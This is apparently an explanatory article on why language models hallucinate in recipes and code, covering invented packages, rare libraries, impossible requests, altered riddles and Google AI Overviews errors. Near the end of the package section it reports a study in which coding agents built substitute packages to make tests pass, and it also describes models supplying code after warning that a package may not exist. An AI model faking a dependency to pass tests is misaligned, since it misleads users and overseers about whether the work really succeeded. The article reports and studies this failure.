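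The programmer Simon Willison has cooked many recipes from Claude and ChatGPT and reports no notable failure, even when he asked for vegan versions or substitutes. He asked many questions while cooking one of them, which gave him a chance to catch mistakes. Soups and salads are also more forgiving than cakes.

Having people read recipes costs less than cooking them, but it misses problems that appear only in cooking. In *Cooking Up Creativity* (2025), 48 participants rated recipes after seeing short summaries, with the option to read the full text. Asking a model to judge taste works even less well. For *The Potential Use of ChatGPT as a Sensory Evaluator of Chocolate Brownies*, the food scientist Damir Torrico gave ChatGPT the ingredients of 15 brownies and asked it to imagine the taste. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Science takes a shot at your afternoon pick-me-up*,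 ChatGPT scored all of them between 8.5 and 9.5 out of 10, including those with fish oil and worm meal.

No published study seems to have tested AI recipes by cooking dishes that range from common to rare. Such a study would need to choose dishes by how often they appear online, take the first recipe the model gives for each, and have cooks follow it exactly. It would also need human-written recipes for the same dishes, since rare dishes may be harder to cook. If 10% of common recipes and 30% of rare ones failed, researchers would have to cook about 60 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *What's Not on the Plate?* (2025) describes a collection of underrepresented Indian recipes that could supply some of the rare dishes.

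Cooks already seem to expect AI recipes to be worse for less common dishes. In *Would You Trust an AI Chef?*, participants trusted AI recipes as much as traditional ones for standard dishes, but less for innovative dishes.

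## Does code get worse as requests move away from common libraries?

Code does get worse as requests move away from common libraries, and the evidence for this is much better than for recipes. Software can quickly check whether a function exists or a program passes its tests, so researchers have examined hundreds of thousands of generated programs. Models often get the details of rare but real libraries wrong. A shortage of training examples explains these errors well, but it is a weaker explanation for why models also invent packages or accept a false package name from the user.

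### Why routine code is reliable

Boilerplate suits next-token prediction because it is common in training text and allows little variation. Bakers publish cookie recipes at both 350 and 375 °F, but a programmer who sets a time limit in `requests` has to name the parameter `timeout`, or the program stops with an error. Wrong names therefore rarely survive in published code, so a model can put nearly all its probability on the right one.

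*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that language models strongly favour Python and widely adopted libraries. If a user asks for a program that downloads a web page and doesn't name a library, the model will probably choose a popular one that it handles well. Wrong code is more likely when the user needs a particular library that few people use.

### Common and rare cloud functions

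Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, measured this risk with CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short Python tasks. Each task needs one function from the libraries that control Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. The model is given the import lines, some variables and a comment describing the goal, such as deleting stored files, and has to write the function call.

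The researchers estimated how familiar each function was by counting how often its name appeared in relevant files of The Stack v2, a very large open collection of code for training models. They classed functions with up to 10 appearances as rare, those with 11 to 100 as medium and the others as common. They then tried each generated call on a dummy function with the same parameters as the real one. A call was valid if it had the right function name, all the required parameters and no nonexistent ones. The test didn't check whether a call would do the right thing, such as delete the right files.

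GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote valid calls for 93.66% of the common functions but only 38.58% of the rare ones. The function counts come from The Stack v2, so they are only a rough guide to GPT-4o's training data, which OpenAI has not published. But the StarCoder2 models, which were trained on The Stack v2, showed the same pattern. The version with 3 billion parameters scored 84% on common functions and 12% on rare ones, while the version with 15 billion scored 89% and 25%.

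An experiment with documentation provides strong evidence that a shortage of examples causes errors in calls to rare functions. Giving the smallest StarCoder2 model the description and parameter list of the right function raised its average score across all tasks from 41.8% to 87.1%. The model could write most of these calls once it had the information, which suggests that rare functions are not simply harder to call. The function's name alone raised the score to only 52.7%, which means much of the missing knowledge concerned parameters.

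In practice, software has to find the right documentation first. In the study, the model wrote a trial call, the software used that call to search the documentation, and the model tried again with the search result in its input. To imitate an imperfect search, the researchers made the search return the right page only half the time.

| Valid calls by GPT-4o (%) | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
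| No documentation | 93.66 | 78.67 | 38.58 |
| Documentation for every call | 54.63 | 53.33 | 47.94 |
| Documentation only when the trial call looked doubtful | 94.15 | 82.00 | 55.43 |

Retrieving documentation for every call raised the score on rare functions to 47.94%, but lowered it by 39 percentage points on common ones. Irrelevant pages interfered with what the model had already learned. All three scores ended up close to 50%, the share of searches that found the right page. That is roughly what we would expect if the model relied on whichever page it received.

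Jain and colleagues avoided most of this damage by retrieving documentation only if the function in the trial call didn't exist or the model had given any part of its name a probability below 0.8. The software then searched for 51% of the rare functions but only 3% of the common ones. This method works because the models tended to give function names lower probabilities when their calls were wrong. The models therefore had a usable signal that a call might be wrong, as the second explanation holds, but without the extra software they wrote the call anyway.

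### Rare languages and private code

More recent studies of frequency have mostly compared programming languages instead of libraries. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) translated 227 difficult tasks into nine languages and counted the public projects in each language on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini solved a task at the first attempt.

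| Language | Public projects | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 78% | 89% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59% | 86% |
| R | 981,000 | 55% | 80% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65% | 69% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 54% | 84% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52% | 73% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32% | 52% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1% | 0.2% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 1% | 1% |

Popularity isn't the only influence, since o3-mini did better in Haskell than in R, which has six times as many projects. But both models failed almost completely in Gleam and MoonBit, which are so new that the models were trained on almost no code in them. Most of the failures in these two languages were basic syntax errors, which were uncommon in most of the other languages.

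In the same study, researchers continued pretraining Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 14 million tokens of MoonBit code and documentation. Its score on 154 easier MoonBit tasks rose from 8% to 37%. The model's size and design stayed the same, so this is good evidence that it had lacked examples. Putting five examples in the prompt was a weaker remedy for the difficult tasks, raising GPT-4o's score from 0.9% to 8.1% in MoonBit but only from 1.0% to 1.2% in Gleam.

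Stronger models may need fewer examples. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) describes a syntax error that Gemma 3 27B made in Triton, an uncommon language for programming graphics chips. OpenAI's o1 and o3 did not make that mistake.

Newer models still fail in sufficiently obscure languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11% in five obscure languages, even with full documentation in the prompt.

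But those languages are deliberately awkward. Whitespace, for example, ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks. The number of examples also didn't predict the scores. The best result was 11.2% in Befunge-98, which had 86 public projects, and 6.2% in Brainfuck, which had 2,028. A scarcity of examples can therefore explain only part of the gap between these languages and Python.

A company's private code is a more practical case of missing training examples. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) describes a preliminary test on an internal Huawei project, using four open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. On average, the models made up 12.75% of their calls to outside libraries and 85.25% of their calls to the project's own functions. The models were small and the test covered only 200 calls, but such a large gap is hard to dismiss. In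 Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, the computer scientist Michael Pradel also expects more hallucinations in private code because standard models weren't trained on it.

### Invented package names

Besides giving wrong parameters for real libraries, models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, looked for names of nonexistent packages in 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models. About half of the prompts were popular questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. Llama 2, an open model, wrote the rest from descriptions of widely downloaded packages.

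The researchers collected names from the install commands in the code. They also asked each model which packages the code and the original task required. Asking this implies that some package is necessary, which may have led the models to invent one. Of the 2.23 million names collected, 19.7% weren't in the registries.

| Model or group | Invented share of package names |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.59% |
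| GPT-4 | 4.05% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.76% |
| Commercial models, average | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek 1B, the best open model | 13.63% |
| Open models, average | 21.7% |

Spracklen and colleagues tested whether the invented names were random by taking 500 prompts that had produced one and running each ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. If a name never comes back, it was probably a chance result of sampling, and asking the model twice would usually expose it. A name that comes back every time is probably the model's most likely answer, so neither asking again nor lowering the sampling temperature would remove it.

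Models invented packages about 10% more often for recent topics, as expected if they had fewer examples to learn from. But when asked whether particular names were valid Python packages, three of the four models tested could tell their own inventions from real packages with more than 75% accuracy. The fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid. This suggests that the other three had information that could have helped them avoid invented packages, but didn't use it fully when writing code.

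Differences between programming languages are harder to interpret. In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o named at least one nonexistent package in 1.8% of its JavaScript responses, 3.5% of its Python responses and 11.0% of its Rust responses. There is probably less Rust code to learn from, which may explain part of the gap. But Rust's registry also had only about a twentieth as many packages as npm, so a guessed name was less likely to match a real package by chance.

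*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five newer models on Spracklen's prompts in April 2026. Four were closed, meaning their developers don't publish the parameters, and the fifth, DeepSeek V3.2, was open. None could use tools such as web search.

| Model | Invented share of package names | Responses with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
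| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

The open model was no longer an outlier, but even the best model did no better than GPT-4 Turbo in 2024. The comparison with 2024 is rough because Churilov took package names only from install commands and import lines and didn't ask the models for more. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names but the fewest responses containing one. At its lowest reasoning setting, it either declined to answer or returned no usable code for 31.5% of prompts.

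Some of these errors probably come from thin coverage in the training data. The recent questions in Spracklen's set date from 2023, and the newer models have very probably trained on later text. They still invented more names for the recent questions than for the older ones, with rates of 3.1% and 2.3% on the Stack Overflow prompts. If the only problem were that a topic appeared after training ended, this difference should have disappeared.

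However, all five models invented the same 104 names. So much agreement would be very unlikely if each model had filled gaps at random. Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials, some of which refer to a package by an informal name, or that they applied naming conventions too widely. In either case, the training text gave the models evidence for the wrong name, which is a different problem from having too few examples.

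### Requests that cannot be met

In those studies, the models produced most of the false names. Dasu and colleagues instead put the false premise in the request. They wrote 270 requests, across six programming languages, that no program could satisfy. Some asked for something theoretically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a plausible package, standard function or language feature that doesn't exist. A smaller group included misspelled package names and altered versions of familiar problems.

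The researchers also wrote 91 solvable versions as controls, changing as little as possible, for example by replacing a fictional package with a real one that did the same job. These controls would expose a model that refused everything. They gave all 361 prompts to 17 open models without tools, ranging from 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, and collected 6,137 responses.

Claude Opus 4.6 judged each response using a note that explained why the request was impossible. Its judgments matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. A response that warned of the problem but still supplied the code counted as a hallucination.

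The models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. On the remaining 15%, they gave a sound answer without refusing, for example by correcting a misspelled name. The hallucination rate ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. Larger models did better, but how much better depended heavily on the type of request.

| Hallucination rate by model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent items | npm and Rust packages only |
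|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The trend for plausible nonexistent items was weak enough to be due to chance. The two sizes of gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, make a cleaner comparison because they were trained with the same method. The version with about 120 billion parameters did slightly better than the 20-billion one on theoretical impossibilities, with a rate of 26% against 30%. On nonexistent items, the rate was 80% for the larger version and 79% for the smaller one.

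This difference probably arises because textbooks and papers often discuss well-known impossibilities, so a larger model can learn more of them. Hardly anyone writes that a particular package doesn't exist, because there are endless unused names. Adding examples can't directly fill that gap. The model has to recognise that it hasn't seen the package before, an ability that is unreliable according to the second explanation.

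### Why `dotenv-vault-lite` looked real

The request for `dotenv-vault-lite` shows how familiar material can make a false answer more convincing. The user has a deadline and needs the package to load environment variables, which are settings that a program reads from its surroundings. Each step of DeepSeek-V3.2's answer resembles what would follow the name of a real package:

1. The requested name starts with `dotenv`, a real and very popular package that does this job, and adds two words that would suit a related product.
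2. The response opens with `npm install dotenv-vault-lite`, which has exactly the right form for an install command.
3. It then loads the package and calls `config()`, as a program would with `dotenv`.
4. It adds the options `path`, `encoding` and `debug`, which are real options in `dotenv`.
5. It offers a version for TypeScript, a language related to JavaScript, along with the security tip.

The package is fictional, but nearly everything else in the request describes `dotenv` well. The model had plenty of relevant examples but failed to identify them as belonging to a different package. The correct response was to point this out and suggest `dotenv`. Sixteen of the 17 models hallucinated on this request.

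The models avoided the trap 86% of the time when the request misspelled a real package, but fabricated an answer 94% of the time when it contained a well-formed fictional npm name. A faulty familiarity signal could explain this difference, because a misspelling looks odd while `dotenv-vault-lite` consists of familiar parts. Training that rewards completing tasks could also explain it, because a model can correct a typo and still complete the task, but has to tell the user that a fictional package doesn't exist.

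The differences between registries suggest that a shortage of examples doesn't fully explain these errors. Models fabricated answers about nonexistent packages 94% of the time for npm but 63% for PyPI, although JavaScript is one of the most common languages in public code. The reason may be npm's size. Its more than 4 million registered names cover almost any plausible combination of words, so models may be less likely to reject an unfamiliar one. This would also fit Churilov's finding that models invented fewer JavaScript names than Python names on ordinary questions, since more of their npm guesses would happen to exist.

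Hallucination rates also varied with the wording of the request. Models hallucinated 64% of the time when asked for an example for internal documentation, and 43% of the time when the user said they were learning the language. Each request appeared in only one wording, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap. But it matches the earlier finding that models challenge a false assumption less often when the question takes it for granted.

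Dasu and colleagues found only one wrongful refusal in 1,547 responses to the solvable controls, so the models could have refused more often without obviously becoming overcautious. In 19% of the hallucinations, the response warned that the item might not exist or the task might be impossible, then supplied the code anyway. That share is uncertain because the judge and the human labels agreed on the type of hallucination only 67% of the time. We would expect models to write code after such a warning if training rewarded attempts more than refusals, but the study didn't compare training methods, so it can't confirm this cause.

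MiniMax-M3 was the main exception among the large models. It hallucinated on 31% of the plausible nonexistent items, and on 50% of the npm and Rust packages. It also used up its output limit without giving an answer on 28 of the 361 prompts, eight of which were solvable.

### Closed models and tools

No one seems to have published a repeat of this experiment with closed models such as Claude, Gemini or the main GPT series. Churilov found that closed models still invent packages when they answer from memory, but those prompts didn't include a false name. Krishna and colleagues did include false names in some requests to 11 models, one of which was GPT-4o. Across all 11, requests that named a fictional package produced hallucinations at nearly twice the usual rate, though the researchers made relatively few such requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro also defined some of PhantomBench's invented terms, which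 suggests that closed models can accept false names, but testing a model with medical or legal terms is different from testing it with package names.

Tools such as a registry search could remove many of these errors without a larger model. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking package names while the model is still writing them. A package found this way may still be the wrong one, or unsafe, since attackers can register names that models invent. An assistant may also respond badly when a search fails. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) found that when coding agents couldn't obtain a required package, they usually built a substitute to make the tests pass. Rewarding agents for passing tests would encourage this.

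## Why models also go wrong on well-known dishes and standard problems

Models also fail on material that their training data covers thoroughly, so a shortage of training examples can't explain every error. Pizza, key lime pie and Christmas cake all have many published recipes, yet Google's AI search features have given bad or wrongly attributed instructions for all three. Sometimes a model gives a common answer instead of the right one. In other cases, it combines sources that don't belong together, repeats a bad source, or represents the text in a way poorly suited to the task.

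### One unusual condition in a familiar request

When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking. That is good advice for almost any other place 50 metres away, but the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of brainteasers, has a category of questions that depend on an unstated physical requirement like this one, and models averaged 40% on that category.

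*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains such errors as a competition between a common answer and the right one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the basic idea:

$$\frac{P(\text{common} \mid \text{request})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{request})} = \frac{P(\text{common})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{P(\text{request} \mid \text{common})}{P(\text{request} \mid \text{right})}$$

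The first fraction on the right compares how often the two answers occur in general, and the second compares how well they fit this request.

Many bakers, for example, lower the temperature for chocolate chip cookies from 350 to 325 °F in a fan oven because the fan speeds up cooking. In the invented figures from the first section, 350 °F had a probability of 0.85 and 325 °F had 0.02, a ratio of 42.5. For 325 °F to become more probable than 350 °F, the words "fan oven" would have to be more than 42.5 times as common in recipes that give 325 °F as in recipes that give 350 °F.

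The paper's main theorem assumes that the request doesn't change the balance between the two candidates, which nearly amounts to assuming that the model picks the more common one. This assumption is too strong, because models often do respond to an unusual condition. An appendix relaxes it by letting the request provide evidence of limited strength. The paper's experiments are more informative than the theorem.

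One experiment tested models on 500 everyday choices between two actions. In one of them, a payroll office scans receipts, while a toll agency needs the original for a refund. The user asks what to give payroll. Payroll only needs a copy, but a model chose the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3.6% of the choices wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 36.4%. Missing facts are unlikely to explain these errors, because the request contained the deciding condition.

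The other experiment used 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes someone in terms that fit both people, then adds a fact that rules one out. One description fits both Albert Einstein and the physicist Edward Witten until it adds that the person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The researchers also asked about each scientist separately, for example whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. A model that answered both correctly but still chose Einstein apparently had the facts and failed to use them.

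| Model | Errors, less reasoning | Errors, more reasoning | Share of errors made despite knowing both facts (less / more reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.50% | 3.15% | 78% / 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.76% | 10.26% | 58% / 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.90% | 6.22% | 61% / 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.23% | 10.56% | 55% / 45% |

The last column somewhat overstates how well the models could recall the facts, because the separate questions had yes-or-no answers and a model that guessed would get both right a quarter of the time. But when the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight runs had no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.38%. The models could compare the facts when the prompt included them, but had more trouble when they had to recall them. Gemini's low error rates call for some caution because Gemini helped write the questions.

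The researchers couldn't examine the models' training data, so they didn't show that the more frequent association caused each error.

### From simple ciphers to altered riddles

McCoy, Yao and colleagues had predicted this kind of error in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) from the way models learn. They reasoned that a model should do better on a common task than on an equally difficult rare one if next-token prediction shapes everything it does. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on pairs of such tasks. GPT-4's results were as follows.

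| Common task | Accuracy | Rare counterpart | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 0.33 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0.00 |
| Decode a cipher that moves each letter 3 places | 0.76 | Decode one that moves each letter 2 places | 0.02 |
| Sort words alphabetically | 0.80 | Sort them in reverse | 0.32 |
| Join the first letters of several words | 0.76 | Join the second letters | 0.03 |

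The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so worked examples of it are all over the web. The cipher that moves letters three places is the one Julius Caesar used. Sorting numbers served as a control, because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 0.82 on ascending order and 0.80 on descending order.

The probability of the answer also mattered. When a cipher shifted letters 13 places, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages if the hidden sentence was likely and 13% if it was unlikely. Its mistakes were often fluent. It correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from this cipher, but when the same sentence was encoded with a rarer 12-place shift, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

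Code has similar conventions. Python counts positions from 0, so `"cake"[1]` gives "a". If it counted from 1, the result would be "c". McCoy and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models did worse at working out what a Python program would do with counting from 1.

A year later, the same researchers tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). It nearly closed the gap on the original pairs, scoring 100% on joining first letters and 99.9% on joining second letters. The gap reappeared on harder versions, such as sorting words that all begin with "i". On ciphers, o1's accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The researchers suggested handing such steps to ordinary program code, and current assistants can often do this.

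Newer models still struggled with famous problems that had been slightly changed. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) rewrote 97 well-known logic puzzles to make the answers obvious, but every model did much better on the difficult originals. Some wrong solutions followed the original puzzle's solution almost exactly. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found the same error using 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. A few of the impossible programming requests in the previous section also relied on altered textbook problems.

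*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that familiarity itself can cause errors. In one of its 30 riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so counting the days is enough to explain it. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. The 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles, with 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the real ones. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from treating the riddle as if it still had a trick.

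To measure memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76). A shortage of examples can't explain why models did worse on altered versions of the riddles they had memorised better.

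The models answered without extended reasoning, so 50.7% probably understates what current assistants can do at higher reasoning settings. The wording also invites a trick answer, because people seldom ask "How is this possible?" about a cowboy who arrives on Friday and leaves on Monday. But the human participants saw the same wording and usually gave the plain answer.

### A key lime pie and a Christmas cake

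Adam and Joanne Gallagher run the recipe site Inspired Taste. In February 2026 they published a video comparing their key lime pie with one that AI Mode, Google's conversational search, presented as theirs. PPC Land, a marketing news site, described the differences.

| | Inspired Taste | AI Mode's version |
|---|---|---|
| Condensed milk | 1 can | 2 cans |
| Egg yolks | 5 | 5 |
| Lime juice | The original amount | Less |
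| Lime zest, sugar and cream | All three | None |

AI Mode's version is still a recognisable key lime pie. Leaving out the sugar makes sense because condensed milk is very sweet. But with less juice and twice the milk, each can gets less than half the lime juice it does in the original, so the filling should be much less sharp. The Gallaghers preferred their own pie, but this is weak evidence because they are in a dispute with Google and knew which pie was theirs. They also avoided versions they expected to fail completely. The ingredient lists are better evidence because anyone can compare them. Repeated searches also kept producing different recipes under the same name. The couple reported the same problem with a banana bread, according to PPC Land.

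Adam Gallagher's explanation, reported in Search Engine Land's *Google and AI slop are ruining Thanksgiving for food bloggers*, is that Google combines his ingredients with competitors' instructions, even when people search for his site by name. Outsiders can't confirm which pages went into a particular answer, but a Christmas cake shows why such mixing would matter. *AI slop recipes are taking over the Internet*, a November 2025 Bloomberg story carried by The Star, describes a Google summary that drew on a cake recipe by the food blogger Eb Gargano. The summary gave a baking time of three to four hours at 320 °F (160 °C) for a six-inch cake, which Gargano said would turn it to charcoal.

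Three to four hours is a normal baking time for a large fruit cake, usually in a cooler oven. The time heat takes to reach the centre grows roughly with the square of the cake's size. If the three to four hours came from a recipe for a nine-inch cake, a cake two-thirds as large in every direction would need only about $(2/3)^2$, or 44%, of that time, which is 80 to 107 minutes. The tin size and the time could each be correct in their own recipes and still ruin a cake when used together.

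More published recipes don't necessarily prevent this. Suppose there are $k$ equally popular versions of a dish, each with its own values for $n$ details, and a model picks each detail independently. The chance that all the details come from the same version is

$$k \times \left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^n = k^{1-n}$$

If a model picked each of three details at random, the chance that all three came from the same version would be 1 in 4 with two versions and 1 in 100 with ten. Real models do far better because each new token depends on the text before it, and because some mixtures work well. But a model still has to learn which details belong together as well as which are common. The simple models trained on film records failed in the same way when they joined parts of two true records into a false one.

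Tangermann's *Thanksgiving Dinner Headed for Tragedy as Disastrous AI Recipes Devour Internet* quotes Google telling Bloomberg that its AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, are a "helpful starting point to learn about a dish", which doesn't address whether the instructions are correct. In March 2026, after complaints from recipe writers, Google added more links to their sites in AI Mode, though Search Engine Roundtable doubted that this would stop the mixed recipes. Search Engine Journal's *Google Puts Recipe Links At Top Of AI Mode Responses* reports that a later update put recipe links at the top of relevant answers, along with the creator's name, the ratings and the number of ingredients. These links make the original recipe easier to reach, but they don't correct errors in the generated one.

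### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, AI Overviews suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. The idea came from a joke someone had posted on Reddit 11 years earlier.

AI Overviews uses retrieval, so the model received web pages before it wrote the answer, and the advice to use glue came from one of them. A model that had learned from thousands of ordinary pizza recipes would give "glue" a tiny probability as an ingredient, but the word becomes a likely continuation once a page in the input recommends it. The search system wrongly supplied a joke as a source, and the model then mistook it for advice.

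The answer was faithful to its source but false about cooking, so whether it counts as a hallucination depends on the standard of truth. The distinction affects the remedy. Training on more pizza recipes would do little, since the model already had plenty, and asking again would probably produce the same answer if the search returned the same page. The system needed to choose better pages or detect that this one conflicted with every normal recipe. Retrieval caused a similar problem in the tests of cloud functions, where irrelevant documentation made GPT-4o worse at calls it could already write correctly.

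Publicity can make a bad source harder to remove. Fortune (2024) described a feedback loop in which articles about the strange answers gave the search system more pages that mentioned them. When its reporters searched for pizza, cheese and glue, no AI Overview appeared. Google said it was still refining when to show these summaries.

Bad sources were still a problem two years later, and some may be deliberately misleading. In *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, Dupré (2026) reports FBI allegations that an Oregon man used manipulated AI Overviews to pose as an NFL player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women.

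### Counting letters and citing publications

Models can also fail because they represent the material poorly. Kalai and colleagues give the example of letter counting, where models make errors such as "There are 3 Ls in SPELL". "Spell" is a very common word, but a model processes text as tokens instead of letters, and a whole word may be a single token. The two Ls then don't appear separately in the input, so the model must rely on what it has learned about spelling. If it first writes the word out as S-P-E-L-L, each letter can become a separate token, which makes counting much easier.

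More text containing the word "spell" wouldn't remove this difficulty, just as more examples couldn't help the old trigram models, which predicted each word from only the two before it.

Invented references to books and articles are harder to explain, since real publications usually appear many times in training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database, which either finds the exact entry or returns nothing. A language model produces the author, title and year one token at a time from parameters it also uses for millions of other works, so it can combine a real author with a plausible title. This explanation fits the errors, but they don't test it.

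Asking a model to recall a named recipe is much like asking it for a reference. The model may have learned a lot about key lime pie and still be unable to reproduce the recipe that Inspired Taste published.

### Distance of the topic or of the exact request

People often say that models fail on requests far from their training data. This could mean that the topic is rare, or that the topic is common but the exact request is rare. The cases above help distinguish the two.

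| Case | Common topic? | Common exact request? | Which kind of distance explains the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered cowboy riddle | Yes | No | Exact request |
| Walking to a car wash | Yes | No | Exact request |
| Inspired Taste's key lime pie | Yes | Much less so | Exact request, in part |
| Six-inch Christmas cake | Yes | Less so | Exact request, in part |
| Cheese sliding off pizza | Yes | Probably | Neither |
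| Letters in "spell" | Yes | Not very | Neither, mainly |
| References to real publications | Yes | Often | Neither |

A topic's distance from the training data explains none of these errors, although that explanation works well for obscure programming languages and rarely used libraries. More of the errors make sense if we consider how far the exact request is from the training data. This keeps part of the original explanation, since the training data may contain thousands of Christmas cake recipes but few for six-inch cakes. It doesn't explain the glue, which came from a bad page, or errors that come from how a model represents letters and titles.

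Even the distance between the exact request and the training data does not fully explain these errors. The altered riddle differs from a memorised text by a single word, and it is difficult because almost the same words normally lead to a different answer. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) shows that unfamiliar wording can cause errors too. Models did almost perfectly on most famous probability paradoxes, but their performance fell by over 20% on average when the researchers disguised the same problems. The researchers also altered the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant should normally switch doors, so that the contestant should stay. Several models still recommended switching.

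A better measure would therefore compare how often the training data pairs a request's exact conditions with the right answer and how often it pairs similar requests with a different answer. When both counts are low, as with acorn-flour cookies, a model may spread its probability over several answers, but when the second count is much higher than the first, it can be confidently wrong. On the scientist questions, methods that look for uncertainty in a small Llama model's answers scored only 0.53 to 0.58 at detecting errors, where 0.5 is chance. So a model may show less doubt when it gives a wrong temperature for ordinary cookies in a fan oven than when it answers a request for acorn-flour cookies.

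## Which mistakes show themselves, in the kitchen and in the program

A model can be confidently wrong, so users have to look for mistakes in the result rather than the tone. A program that calls a nonexistent function crashes within seconds, but a jar of beans that spent too little time in the canner can look fine until someone gets ill. The harm a hallucination does therefore depends partly on how soon its effects become visible and whether anyone can still undo them.

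### Invented functions that fail at once

Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argues that invented functions and libraries do less harm than any other hallucination. Running the code produces an error, and the programmer can correct the name or paste the error back into the model. A false statement in prose produces no error, so catching it takes knowledge and a habit of checking. Many developers told Willison they had lost confidence in AI coding tools after seeing one invented method, and he thinks they gave up over a very small obstacle.

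The argument is stronger for coding agents, which can run programs and search files as well as write text. Suppose an agent writes `tidefetch.load(station, timeout=10)` for the imaginary tide-table library. When it runs the program, Python stops with a message that `load()` got an unexpected argument, `timeout`. The agent opens the library's source code, finds `max_wait`, corrects the call and runs it again. This could take less than a minute, and the user might never learn that the first version was wrong.

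A function name invented by a model can help correct the mistake, because it often resembles a real one. De-Hallucinator, a tool by Michael Pradel and Aryaz Eghbali described in Communications of the ACM, searches the user's project for functions with similar names, adds them to the prompt and lets the model try again.

It is hard to say how much current agents gain from running code and reading documentation. Churilov's study excludes agents with retrieval. In the older test of cloud functions, documentation for doubtful calls helped GPT-4o with rare functions, even when the search was unreliable. An agent that can also run the call and read the error should do better. Corrections still take time, and Pradel says that fixing hallucinated code can take a developer longer than writing it by hand.

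### Wrong code that runs

Willison uses "hallucination" only for references to things that don't exist. He says the real risk in AI-written code is mistakes that no compiler catches, which happen all the time. Krycho's rejoinder, *Yes, Hallucinations are the "Least Dangerous"—Exactly*, opens by quoting that passage. The disagreement is partly about what "hallucination" means. Dasu and colleagues define it more broadly, to include false claims about what a real function does, which may never cause a crash.

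Units are a common source of silent mistakes. The `timeout` setting in `requests` is in seconds, while axios, a JavaScript library for the same job, uses milliseconds. A ten-second limit is therefore 10 in the first and 10000 in the second. If a model writes `requests.get(url, timeout=10000)`, the parameter name is right and pages download normally. The mistake matters only when a server stops responding, and then the program can wait for nearly three hours.

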